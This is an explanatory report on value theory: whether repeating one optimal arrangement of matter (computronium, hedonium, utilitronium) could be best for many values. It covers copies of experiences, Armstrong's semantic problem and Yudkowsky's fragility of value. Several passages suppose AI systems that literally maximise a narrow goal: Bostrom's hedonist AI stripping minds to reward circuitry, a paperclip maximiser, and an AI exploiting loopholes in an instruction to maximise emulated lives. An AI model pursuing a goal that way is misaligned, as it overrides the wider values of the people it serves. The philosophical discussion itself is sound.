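# Whether one uniform arrangement of matter could be best for many values

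## What computronium, hedonium and utilitronium are

Computronium, hedonium and utilitronium are hypothetical arrangements of ordinary matter. Computronium would compute as much as a given amount of matter can, hedonium would produce as much pleasurable experience as possible, and utilitronium would score as high as possible by whatever standard of value one chooses. Philosophers and futurists use them to ask what a far-future civilisation should do if it could rearrange every planet and star within its reach as it liked. Some hold that it should find the most valuable pattern and repeat it everywhere. Others reply that no repeated pattern could be best for anyone who values many different things. The disagreement belongs to value theory, the part of ethics that deals with what makes one outcome better than another.

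### Computronium

"Computronium", the oldest of the three words, was first used to describe a real machine. It blends "computer" with "neutronium", and the earliest quotation in Wiktionary's *computronium* is from a short article by Ivan Amato, Science News' *Computronium* (February 1990). Amato reported that the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli thought of his machine CAM-8 as computronium, a flexible "element" that could mimic every other element or particle, real or imagined. CAM-8 ran cellular automata, which are grids of cells, like the pixels of a screen, that interact by fixed rules. With well-chosen rules, such a grid can imitate a flowing liquid or a chemical reaction. In 1991 Toffoli and the physicist Norman Margolus coined the phrase "programmable matter" for the machine, according to Chen (2021), an article for the American Physical Society. Amato wrote about computronium again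 that August, in *Science*. The word is therefore at least a year older than the 1991 date that people often give for it.

Toffoli prized versatility, but the later meaning of computronium has more to do with quantity. Margolus supplied that meaning in 1992, when he compared building ever smaller and more efficient computers to refining an ore, with the computing power latent in the laws of physics as the metal. He asked whether engineers could ever reach complete purity. When a member of a mailing list later asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined the word, Leitl (1998) replied with an extract from a forthcoming paper by Margolus, who expected a small chunk of computronium to outdo all the computers then in the world combined. In Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*, a character proposes turning all the available "dumb matter" into computronium and thinking with it.

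The definition of computronium doesn't specify what it computes, which matters for ethics because its value depends on what it is used for. A galaxy of computronium might run weather forecasts, run a billion civilisations, or sit idle.

### Hedonium

Hedonium is computronium that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. Carl Shulman defined it this way in a post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), and used "dolorium" for computronium that produces the most pain. EA Forum's *Hedonium*, a wiki entry from the effective altruism movement, credits him with the word "hedonium". The idea is older, since contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, were discussing "orgasmium" by January 2011. The LessWrong entry on hedonium still gives that as a synonym.

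Shulman wanted to know what a hedonistic utilitarian, who judges outcomes by their pleasure minus their pain, should expect from the colonisation of the galaxy. The Sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and very efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems for far less energy than animals need. If a civilisation spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium, the pleasure would be so great that all human and animal life on Earth would be a rounding error beside it. The net pleasure of a colonised galaxy is then roughly

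(hedonium × H) − (dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure that a unit of hedonium yields and D the pain that a unit of dolorium yields. Shulman's default guess was that H equals D. Animals may feel agony more keenly than delight, because death costs an animal far more reproductive success than one mating gains it, but a designer who simply sets pleasure to maximum is free of that bookkeeping. A commenter, Gwern, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy and that pain is easy to induce. Shulman's answer was that evolution tied pain to damage, and artificial minds need not copy the tie. Neither man had any measurement of H or D to offer, so the equality is a starting assumption and no more than that.

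Adding up pleasure in this way applies the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if its sum of wellbeing is greater. For example, ten people who each have a wellbeing of 5 give a sum of 50, and a hundred people who each have a wellbeing of 1 give a sum of 100. On the total view, the larger world is better, even though everybody in the smaller one has a better life. A person can accept the total view without accepting hedonism, the claim that wellbeing consists of pleasure. Someone who does so because they think friendship or knowledge also makes a life go well has no particular reason to expect hedonium to give the largest sum.

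In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined an artificial intelligence with hedonism as its final goal. It makes hedonium by building computronium and running euphoric digital minds on it. To save resources, it leaves out every faculty that pleasure doesn't require. It might simulate only the reward circuitry, with no memory, perception or language, or model the mind coarsely and skip the lower-level workings of neurons. It might also look up the results of common computations in a table, or let many minds share most of their machinery. Hedonium's repeating unit, the smallest piece whose repetition makes up the whole, could therefore be much simpler than a human brain, and need not contain anything we would recognise as a life.

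Neither Shulman's definition nor Bostrom's mentions uniformity. Uniformity follows from the assumption that a single design produces pleasure most efficiently, so any departure from it wastes matter. The LessWrong entry builds this assumption into its definition, which describes hedonium as a "homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" in constant bliss.

### Utilitronium

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. A standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose utility function counts only paperclips. A world with eleven paperclips scores 11 and a world with ten scores 10, regardless of whether either world contains anyone, or whether they are happy. Utilitronium is roughly homogeneous matter arranged to score as high as possible on a given utility function, so it is paperclips for the paperclip maximiser and hedonium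 for the hedonistic utilitarian.

"Utility" in this sense is a score, and need not be a feeling. This caused some confusion early on. In a LessWrong exchange, one contributor objected to treating orgasmium and utilitronium as a single topic, since utilitronium need not be sentient, and Vladimir Nesov added in January 2011 that utility is not necessarily something anyone experiences. The philosopher David Pearce still uses "utilitronium" only for matter optimised for bliss, in Pearce (2019), *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*. The EA Forum entry gives both that narrow sense and a wider one, which covers whatever a utilitarian of any school regards as the ultimate bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences for a preference utilitarian. The widest sense, which includes even paperclips, is the useful one here because this report's question is about values in general.

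It is unclear who coined "utilitronium". A pseudonymous contributor, PeerInfinity, created the LessWrong wiki page on 7 June 2010, noting that the concept was missing from Wikipedia and hard to find by search but had come up in LessWrong comments, so the word is older than the page (LessWrong edit history, 2010). The first version of the page already had a link for "utilitronium shockwave", so that phrase has no known author either. An early draft added that a classical utilitarian's utilitronium would probably be computronium simulating minds in the highest possible pleasure, an idea Shulman named "hedonium" two years later.

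A utilitronium shockwave would convert all reachable matter into utilitronium as fast as possible. Pearce describes self-copying probes that spread the material at or near the speed of light through the Galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the supercluster, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. He thinks classical utilitarians are committed to launching one if they can, even if that is many centuries away, because in their theory value counts the same whenever it occurs.

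### The claim about complex values

On 14 July 2010 Nesov rewrote the wiki page into its current form. After the paperclip example, *Utilitronium*, as published on LessWrong's sister site, Alignment Forum, continues: "For more complex values, no homogeneous organization of matter will have optimal utility." The entry gives no argument for this claim, only a link to a page on the complexity of value.

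The sentence makes a stronger claim than it seems to, because it covers every set of values beyond some unstated degree of complexity and every homogeneous arrangement, including those nobody has thought of. It is also hard to reconcile with the definition two sentences earlier. If utilitronium has to be both homogeneous and the best possible use of matter, then none exists for people with complex values. If it only has to be the best homogeneous arrangement, it exists for them too, but they should want something else. On either reading, the claim is that such people would lose something if one pattern were repeated everywhere. Whether that is true depends on what "complex values" and "homogeneous" mean.

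### Three senses of "many values"

In the sense most familiar to philosophers, a person has many values if she thinks that several irreducibly different kinds of thing are good in themselves. This view is called value pluralism, and the view that only one kind of thing is good in itself is called value monism. If a friendship brings two people exactly as much worry as joy over a lifetime and does nothing for anybody else, a hedonist, who is a monist about pleasure, must say that it adds no value to the world. A pluralist who counts friendship as good in itself can disagree. As Pummer (2017) notes, most pluralists accept that pleasure is good in itself and deny only that it is the sole such good. They would therefore have to object to a universe of hedonium because of what it lacks, since they would still think it had real, possibly enormous, value.

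The line between monism and pluralism is blurry in places. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out, some theories are monist only in name, because a word like "wellbeing" may cover several separate goods. Even hedonism has to account for pain as well as pleasure, and Shulman's sum has a separate term for each. A milder pluralism holds that many different things are good, but all because of one underlying property. G. E. Moore held a view of this kind, and he added that the value of a combination can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. So even a monist about goodness might object to a universe with only one ingredient.

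The complexity of value is the thesis that human values cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. It neither implies pluralism nor follows from it, so an argument that works for one may fail for the other. Given some way to measure pleasure and knowledge, a rule that scores each world by their sum has two values but fits on one line. A monist who thought that only beauty mattered might need a very long description of which things are beautiful. Judging by its wording and its link, the wiki sentence is about complexity, though a reader could easily take it to be about pluralism.

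"Many values" can also mean that different people, or different moral theories, disagree. Suppose a hedonist and a paperclip maximiser have to share a galaxy. Each has simple values and would fill the whole galaxy with one material if left alone. If they split it, half becomes hedonium and half becomes paperclips. The result is mixed because two parties share the galaxy, even though neither wanted variety.

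### Two senses of "uniform"

A uniform arrangement repeats one pattern throughout the available matter, and the pattern may be in the hardware or in the programs it runs. In Margolus (1993), *CAM-8*, Margolus argued that the densest computation the laws of physics allow is available only in a format that mimics the local character of those laws, and that fine-grained grids of cells suit this format well. In a passage that Leitl quoted five years later, he predicted large crystalline arrays of identical elements, because identical elements are easier to design, build, test and control. For irregular computations, he wrote, engineers would "put the irregularities into the program, not the hardware". Such a crystal would have the same construction everywhere, but one region could simulate a city while the next simulated an ocean. Hedonium, as Bostrom describes it, would have uniform programs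 as well as uniform hardware.

Whether an arrangement is uniform also depends on scale. A trillion exact copies of a planet with forests, universities, concert halls and several billion people leading different lives would look uniform from a great distance, with the planet as the repeating unit. Somebody walking down a street on any of the copies would still meet as much variety as on the original. The phrase "homogeneous organization of matter" does not settle whether this counts. If it does, the wiki's claim has to cover copies of even the best planet anyone could design, and that is much harder to defend than the claim that a block of hedonium leaves something out.

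The trillion planets also raise the question of whether a copy's value depends on how many other copies exist. Separability is the condition that the ranking of two populations does not depend on anything that exists unchanged in both cases. Suppose settlers can fill an empty planet with a million musicians or a million gardeners, all equally happy, and the rest of the galaxy is already full of musicians. Under separability, the existing musicians are irrelevant to the choice because they exist either way. Choosing the gardeners because the galaxy already has enough music therefore violates separability.

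The total view satisfies the condition, because the unchanged population adds the same amount to both sums and so cannot affect which is larger. A view that ranks worlds by average wellbeing violates it. A world with one person at 10 has a higher average than a world with ten people at 8, but if ten more people at 0 exist in both worlds, the averages become about 0.9 and 4, and the second world ranks higher.

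## The case for repeating one best arrangement

A hedonistic utilitarian who accepts the total view can argue for a uniform universe in four steps:

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
2. The value of an experience in one place adds to the value of experiences everywhere else.
3. Matter and energy are limited.
4. A civilisation should therefore find the arrangement that yields the most pleasure from a given amount of matter or energy, and repeat it wherever it can.

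Many people reject step 1, often because they would refuse to plug into a machine that supplied any experience they wanted. They can still follow the rest of the argument if they replace pleasure with another single good, such as beauty.

The ambition is much older than the word "hedonium". In 1881 the economist F. Y. Edgeworth hoped that a science of society would one day rank with celestial mechanics, with every soul realising "the maximum energy of pleasure". *Hedonium*, a page of quotations on the subject, reprints the passage next to Bostrom's. Edgeworth had human souls in mind and apparently didn't consider that something else might realise more pleasure.

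### Why a mixture loses value

Step 4 follows from the others by a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a civilisation has R units of energy to divide among several designs. Design 1 yields v₁ units of pleasure per unit of energy and receives r₁ units of energy, design 2 yields v₂ and receives r₂, and so on. The total pleasure is

V = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + …, where r₁ + r₂ + … = R.

If design 1 has the highest yield, moving one unit of energy to it from design 2 raises the total by v₁ − v₂, however much of design 1 already exists. The same is true for every other design, so the civilisation should put all its energy into design 1, for a total of v₁R. This holds even when the yields are close. With 100 units of energy and yields of 10 and 9.9, an even split gives 995 units of pleasure and design 1 alone gives 1,000.

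If two designs tie for best, every mixture of them is equally good, so a hedonist may choose uniformity but has no duty to. The case for repetition also requires that a design's pleasure per unit of energy stay constant as it receives more energy. If a mind with twice the energy felt three times the pleasure, minds should keep merging until signal delays cancelled the gains. The best use of a solar system might then be one enormous mind in which nothing repeats, except perhaps the circuits.

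In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) pointed out that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, which need not involve the most intense pleasure. A designer might do best by concentrating pleasure in a few ecstatic experiences or by spreading it across a great many mild ones. Nobody knows which, so the repeating unit of hedonium could be an ecstatic mind or a faintly pleased one.

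The best design may also depend on location, since the best one near a hot star may be a poor one in the cold gas between stars. Every design needs equipment for power, cooling and repair. A hedonist would have to count that equipment as part of the repeating unit and let the unit vary with local conditions, so real hedonium would be only roughly uniform, and only within a region.

### What would remain of a mind

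Some arrangements of matter might yield enormously more value than others from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that biological minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, and that mass-produced digital minds might collectively benefit vastly from small amounts of resources. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the design with the highest yield resembled a human being.

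The hedonist AI in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* applies the same arithmetic within a single mind when it cuts out memory, perception and language. Each faculty uses energy, and if it adds no pleasure, that energy would produce more pleasure by running another copy of the reward circuitry. If, for example, a complete emulation of a person uses 100 units of energy and its reward circuitry uses 2, the AI could run 50 copies of the circuitry on the energy needed for one person.

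In Bostrom's scenario, the AI keeps whatever matters "according to its definition of pleasure", so the outcome depends on that definition. Perhaps delight that a mind cannot hold on to for even a second isn't pleasure. If so, an AI with a cruder definition would fill the universe with circuitry that feels nothing, and by its own definition it would have fully succeeded.

People who like the idea of a universe full of happy simulated lives may therefore be picturing the wrong thing. The forum post *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* describes a virtual space where people meet one another, learn skills, create art and pursue goals. It then objects that we have very little reason to expect maximising pleasure to produce anything like this. A hedonist can accept that prediction, since she values art and company only for the pleasure they give.

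Shulman's question about whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient matters to someone who must decide today whether to help bring about a colonised galaxy, with no say in what the colonists build there. A benevolent civilisation that controls its own resources can rank its designs without knowing how much pain a joule could produce, because it will build no dolorium. Shulman argued on Reflective Disequilibrium that if the two are equally efficient, the person deciding today needs to expect only moderately more hedonium than dolorium to justify helping. Weak benevolence among the colonists could be enough, as could a few colonists choosing to turn themselves into hedonium for their own enjoyment.

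A commenter on his post doubted that either material would exist in quantity, because colonists who use their resources for reproduction would outcompete those who use them for bliss. He also expected the two amounts to rise and fall together, because if a powerful faction wanted hedonium, its rivals could extort resources by threatening to make dolorium. Another commenter asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats of extreme pain. These points concern what colonists are likely to do, and a hedonist can be pessimistic about that and still think a universe of hedonium would be best.

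### Who accepts the conclusion

The people who set out the argument most carefully have mostly not endorsed it. Shulman wrote about what hedonistic utilitarians should expect. When a commenter who cared more about preventing torture asked for advice, he replied that a narrow post was not the place to give it. Bostrom described what an AI with a hedonistic goal would do, but elsewhere in the same book suggested setting aside a preserve for humans.

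The philosopher William MacAskill published a draft theory that gives weight to variety. In his reply to comments in *The Saturation View*, he reports that a number of people really do think a homogeneous future is the best possible one and don't share the intuition against it. He calls this "totally fair", though he adds that people normally use the phrase "tiling the universe with hedonium" as an insult.

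David Pearce, a negative utilitarian who puts the relief of suffering first, derives the conclusion from classical utilitarianism but does not embrace it. He thinks this "disguised implication" stayed hidden because the theory's founders wrote for legislators and did not consider redesigning matter. He also thinks that, for the foreseeable future, even strict classical utilitarians should work for a milder goal, in which people are always happy but their happiness still rises and falls with what they learn about the world.

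In the forum posts *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, Pearce (2014) looked for a policy that rival utilitarians could all accept. He suggested filling the space around the inhabited region with hedonium. Classical utilitarians would get what their theory demands, and negative utilitarians and most preference utilitarians would have no reason to object, provided that nobody suffered. He hedged the first claim, writing that classical utilitarianism "mandated(?)" the hedonium. He added that if he expected a sudden explosion of machine intelligence, and didn't want to become utilitronium himself, he might regard AI researchers who are classical utilitarians as a severe existential risk.

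Readers can therefore take the same derivation as a plan or as a reason to abandon classical utilitarianism, depending on whether they are more confident in the premises or in their dislike of the result.

### Whether exact copies add value

According to step 2, values in different places add up. For pleasure, this requires identical copies to produce separate experiences. If a trillion identical circuits produced only one experience between them, a galaxy of hedonium would contain no more pleasure than a thimbleful.

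Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two atom-for-atom identical brains, each of which would produce a certain experience if it existed alone. Duplication is the view that the pair produces two distinct but exactly similar experiences, while Unification is the view that it produces one experience with two physical bases. This question differs from whether there are two persons, since one person might have two experiences, or two persons might share one.

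Bostrom defended Duplication, partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, making an exact copy of a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and a torturer could excuse himself by finding another brain that was already in the same state. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thought the cosmological evidence suggested, chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, regardless of what we do. Unification would then imply that nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

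He also argued that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will read 3.1 instead. We trust our own reading because accurate observers vastly outnumber misled ones. But if identical experiences merge into one, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 occurs exactly once, so accurate readings no longer vastly outnumber misled ones. Unification also has the odd implication that your brain could stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a state that some brain in a distant galaxy had already been in.

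These arguments considerably weaken Unification, but the appeal to infinity creates a problem for hedonists who hold the total view. If the universe already contains infinite pleasure, adding another galaxy of it doesn't increase the total, even if every copy counts. The case of the tortured copy seems the strongest argument because it doesn't depend on infinity.

Bostrom could find only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had defended the other side in print. Zuboff imagined swapping two identical brains, at opposite ends of an operating table, piece by piece. If you were one of the brains, he argued, you would end up at the far end without there being any moment when you crossed the table, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replied that there are two streams of experience throughout, one at each end, whether we describe the operation as moving the brains or as replacing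 their parts. His view seems to fit common sense. Pruss's *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* says we have "a very strong intuition" that duplicating a mind and its surroundings in a distant part of the universe doubles the number of conscious minds.

A better argument against counting copies is that the count may have no definite answer. This is the argument for what a forum post, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, calls the Ignore-Copies view. An example from Bostrom illustrates the problem. A computer is running a conscious program, and an imaginary plane runs lengthwise through each of its wires, so that the current on one side never crosses to the other. There is still one computer. If someone then slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, each half can respond separately to changes in its inputs. Bostrom holds that one experience becomes two at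 this moment, and that pulling the halves apart afterwards adds nothing.

In this idealised model, the signal's strength does not affect the computation, so a builder of hedonium would want to keep splitting every wire until the signals became too weak to be reliable. Someone who doubts that copies count will find it hard to believe that a sheet of plastic could double the good in a machine without changing what it computes.

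Bostrom concluded that the number of experiences can be a fraction, because insulation can be more or less leaky and components more or less reliable. A computer whose parts only tend to work as they should might produce 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same from the inside, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a certain headache than when two people do. A hedonist who accepts fractional experiences therefore has a quantity to add up even in borderline cases.

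In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, LessWrong contributor Wei Dai imagined an all-knowing being telling you that humanity lives in a simulation, which runs in 100 identical copies that never influence one another. The organisation that maintains the copies is running out of money. It can either keep one copy for certain or accept a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one in either case, so someone who gives every copy full weight should be indifferent. Dai preferred the certain option and took this as a sign that extra copies add little.

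But this preference is weak evidence. Many people would make the same choice if the 100 simulations held 100 different civilisations, because they dread losing everything. A fairer test would remove the risk and vary only whether the lives are identical.

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, devised such a test. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and terminally ill, and there is just enough time to scan their brains and continue their lives as emulations. The operators can run N different people once each, or run the same life of Alice N times. Each emulation is deterministic and isolated from the outside world, in a simulated environment rich enough for a worthwhile life. All the lives are equally good, the emulated people never learn about the copies, and nobody outside is affected. Kent thought it hardly mattered whether the lives ran at the same time or one after another. If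 each life has value V, both options are worth N × V, and Alice's N lives would probably cost less because they require only one scan.

Kent distinguished two ways to reject that sum. According to replication futility, running Alice's life N times is worth no more than running it once. According to replication inferiority, the repeats may be worth something, but less than N different lives. A person can hold either view while accepting Duplication. She can agree that Alice's second emulation has experiences of its own and still deny that those experiences make the universe better. Bostrom's arguments about how many experiences there are would then not change her mind, but she would have to explain why copying a tortured Alice is so plainly bad.

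Kent leaned towards inferiority but had trouble justifying it. We value the eleventh orange less than the first because we tire of oranges, but nobody in the experiment could tire of Alices. He also felt that giving Alice N lives and Bob none would be unjust. That feeling may explain much of why the example seems persuasive, but it doesn't apply to hedonium, which involves no dying Bob who is passed over. His remaining reason is his sense that a universe with a billion identical Alices is "less interesting and less good" than one with a billion different people. The hedonist can agree that it is less interesting without agreeing that it is less good, because she doesn't count being interesting as a value.

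### Why tiny variations bring uniformity back

Unification gives someone who wants a varied universe very little of what she wants, even though it makes exact repetition pointless. If experiences merge only when they are exactly alike, the slightest difference keeps them apart, and on the total view each then counts in full. If one blissful experience is worth 10, adding an identical one leaves the total at 10, but adding one with a slightly different shade of blue in the background raises it to 20.

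Such differences are easy to produce. Seventy background details with ten possible settings each allow 10⁷⁰ versions of an experience, more than there are atoms in the Milky Way. A hedonist who accepted Unification would find the most efficient experience and make each copy distinct by changing details that don't matter. MacAskill found the same difficulty when he tried to base his theory of variety on Unification. The best future would contain a huge number of almost identical lives that differed only in unimportant ways, so the theory didn't address the worry that had led him to the subject.

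Unification would change the design somewhat. A mind reduced to its reward circuitry, with no senses and no memory, might have nothing that could vary. The builder would have to put back some small capacity, perhaps for perceiving a patch of colour, which would use extra energy. The result would still look uniform to anyone who inspected it.

Kent thought that if exact copies of a life add nothing, near-copies add almost nothing. He supposed that one of Alice's emulations has a glitch, so that once or twice in her life a single point in her visual field is briefly the wrong shade. It seems absurd that this glitch should make a worthless repetition as valuable as a whole new life. He warned that an artificial intelligence told to maximise the number of emulated lives would run the least resource-intensive one everywhere, and that if its instructions excluded exact copies, it would run small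 variations on a single life instead.

His principle of continuity is persuasive, but it conflicts with combining Unification and the total view, which together make value jump as soon as two experiences differ at all. A hedonist can avoid the jump by adopting Duplication and counting every copy in full. The other way to avoid it is to let the value of a life depend on how similar it is to others, but then value no longer adds up as step 2 requires. A hedonist has no reason to want variety that people would notice, whether they count every copy or only distinct experiences.

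Kent also saw that discounting lives for similarity is dangerous. It requires a measure of how far apart two lives are, and people could use that measure to belittle groups they dislike. He suggested treating any two human lives today as so far apart that the question of discounting doesn't arise. The question may be unavoidable for a civilisation spread across many stars, because if the possible lives form a bounded space in the right mathematical sense, some lives in a large enough population must be close to others.

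### Whether there is one thing to maximise

The arithmetic behind step 4 also works only if pleasure comes in units, or "hedons", that a designer can count. Knutsson challenged Shulman on this point. Suppose someone asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and proposes to compare how many "fearons" and "pridons" a joule could produce. They would first need to know what counts as one unit of each. Knutsson thought that "hedons per joule" had the same problem and might turn out to be meaningless.

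A unit of pleasure can be defined as the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. This might work for people comparing moderately pleasant experiences in a laboratory. But a machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might generate an immense number of them without enjoying itself very much by any ordinary standard, and Knutsson suspected that some of us would feel it had cheated. Other definitions would favour other machines, so there would be as many kinds of hedonium as there are ways of measuring pleasure, and a civilisation that picked the wrong kind would waste everything it used.

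Part of this doubt comes from the variety of pleasures. Taking a hot bath and solving a hard problem feel so different that it is unclear what the two pleasures have in common, let alone which contains more of it. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, answers that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. On this view, the two pleasures can be compared despite their differences, just as the sounds of a flute and a drum can be compared in loudness. If Moen is right, a best design may well exist, but the designer would still have no way to measure where experiences fall on that dimension in a mind unlike any that has existed.

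Some people also doubt that pleasure can increase without limit. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (2022), mentions an Epicurean view on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If no pleasure is greater than perfect contentment, a designer has no reason to aim for ecstasy, and the immense pleasures in Shulman's calculation do not exist. Most hedonists believe they have felt something better than the absence of discomfort, and their experience is reasonable evidence that they have.

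### Armstrong's semantic problem

Another doubt is whether a stripped-down mind could be happy at all. The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised it in *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015), starting with a deliberately silly program that keeps a number called "My_happiness" at its maximum and endlessly repeats to itself that it has ultimate happiness. Suppose the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swap meanings. The program hasn't changed, but by its own description it has gone from perfect bliss to perfect misery, because its happiness was only ever a label.

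Armstrong thought that a symbol gets its meaning from a working connection with the things it stands for. He compared several processes that all produce Napoleon's thoughts during a battle. In one, Napoleon is a simulation fighting a virtual battle. In another, the thoughts occur in a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by chance through random motion. The virtual Napoleon's ideas about cavalry match something in his world, and events can prove him wrong. The Boltzmann brain has the same thoughts in the same order, but they match nothing around it, and Armstrong denied that it understood anything.

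By this standard, a program needs many working faculties to be really happy. If the blissful experience includes a fond memory, the program must be able to store, retrieve and use memories. A pointer to a memory module that never runs is not enough, because someone could replace the module's contents without altering the program. If the experience includes looking forward to something, the program must have expectations that can turn out wrong, and it must revise them when they do. These are among the faculties and computations that Bostrom's AI removes or replaces with a table.

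Armstrong also thought that repetition itself could destroy meaning. If every copy of a mind expects the same thing, the expectation comes true in all of them or in none, whereas some real expectations are met and others aren't. A mind that believes it is free to explore would also be mistaken, because other copies occupy all the space. Both points seem weak. A single life can contain thousands of expectations, some fulfilled and some disappointed, and repeating that life doesn't change the proportions. A large enough virtual landscape would give the mind room to explore.

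The best reply came from a commenter who thought Armstrong had confused what it takes for a symbol to have meaning with what it takes for a creature to feel something. A mouse may enjoy its food without having any concept of enjoyment. The commenter cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that a mental representation becomes conscious when, among other things, the whole system can use it to guide attention and action, and the subject experiences it as happening now and as part of a world. Conditions like these might rule out a bare reward circuit, but they would only limit how densely a civilisation could pack pleasure into matter, and an animal-level mind might satisfy them.

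Armstrong answered that the minimum was probably above the human level, because a mind needs a sufficiently complex environment to give its symbols meaning. Another commenter offered as a counterexample people with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, who could presumably feel intense pleasure while doing almost nothing else. Armstrong asked whether, if the rest of such a person's brain could be removed without changing anything, the person had in effect already lost it. This casts doubt on whether they are still people in any full sense, but it leaves open whether they feel pleasure, which is all the hedonist claims.

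Even if Armstrong is right, he has mainly shown that the repeating unit must be larger. At the end of his essay he considered a universe of complex agents who choose, explore and interact, and who are as happy as their makers can manage. He said he would probably not object to it, though he was not sure "hedonium" was the best name. A hedonist could treat such an agent and its simulated town as one unit, and ask which town yields the most pleasure per joule. Each transfer of energy from the second-best town to the best would still raise the total.

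## The claim that complex values rule out a uniform optimum

The wiki sentence about complex values gives a link instead of an argument, but several essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, contain what is needed for a strong one. People value many things for their own sake, and these values do not reduce to one another. A pattern small enough to repeat everywhere would serve some of them and leave out others, and leaving out even one may ruin the result. People also value novelty, so repetition itself looks like a loss.

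### Why the values seem irreducible

Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* starts with a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and might even be more fun than doing the science, but said he would make sure never to take them. In his view, a discovery has value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody ever sees has no value for him either. He concludes that he has many terminal values (things he wants for their own sake), "none of them strictly reducible to anything else".

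A hedonist might reply that Yudkowsky refuses the pill because refusing makes him happier. One commenter argued similarly that if an action has no further reason behind it, we should by convention call the final reason happiness. But this changes the meaning of the word. If "happiness" means whatever a person ultimately wants, a designer of hedonium learns nothing about what to build. Yudkowsky answers that a result can be welcome without being the only reason for an action. Someone who takes ibuprofen while writing an essay ends up in less pain, but relief need not be their only or main reason for taking it. To reduce every value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that matters in any decision.

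In *Complexity of value* (2016), Yudkowsky uses a list from the philosopher William Frankena to show how many values there may be. The list has more than thirty things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake, including pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, self-expression, security, a fair distribution of goods, a good reputation, and "adventure and novelty".

A long list of values doesn't prove that they are separate, since people may want freedom only because free people tend to be happier. Yudkowsky tests this by comparing a weak agent that wants only happiness with a powerful one. The weak agent can make only small changes, so it might give people a little more freedom because that makes them a little happier. The powerful agent can rearrange matter as it likes, so it makes a large number of brains, sets them all to maximum happiness, and doesn't need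 to give them freedom. Anyone who regrets the loss of freedom must have valued it for more than the happiness it brought. A committed hedonist won't regret it, so the test persuades only people who already had some sympathy with pluralism, though that is probably most people.

Yudkowsky also thinks that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that fully describes them would be long. He reasons partly from counting. Most 1,000-byte strings can't be described much more briefly, and he notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 could be compressed to 990 bytes. (The true share is below 1 in 10²³.) But this applies to strings picked at random, and human values were not picked that way. A brain also contains a good deal of complexity that its owner might happily discard, such as an involuntary tic or a weakness for gambling. The counting argument is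 a reason to distrust one-line theories of value, but it can't show that all of them are wrong, and Yudkowsky concedes that he has no general demonstration.

Even if Yudkowsky is right that values are complex, the best arrangement could still be uniform. In another of his examples, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe tiled with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more, a human in a virtual world. The teacher explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Yudkowsky uses the exchange to show how many separate facts the teacher has to supply. Each correction makes the repeating unit larger and more elaborate, but the teacher never tells the AI to stop repeating it.

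### How losing one value could ruin the rest

The fragility of value is the thesis that leaving out a small part of our values can destroy most of the worth of the future. People compare it to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in which an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may achieve none of the value, rather than the 95 per cent one might expect.

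Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, our desire not to do the same thing repeatedly. It replays "a single highly optimized experience" for the rest of time, everywhere it can reach. A second mind cares about feelings but not about what they refer to, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible.

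The unconscious discoverer is the most convincing of these examples, because most of us think a universe without any experience would have no value. The mind without boredom is less convincing, because most pluralists should say that its future, like a universe of hedonium, has a great deal of value but falls far short of what was possible. Calling that future worthless requires a stronger view than pluralism. Yudkowsky says that his full defence would draw on about three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, but the essay itself relies mostly on the reader's reaction to the examples.

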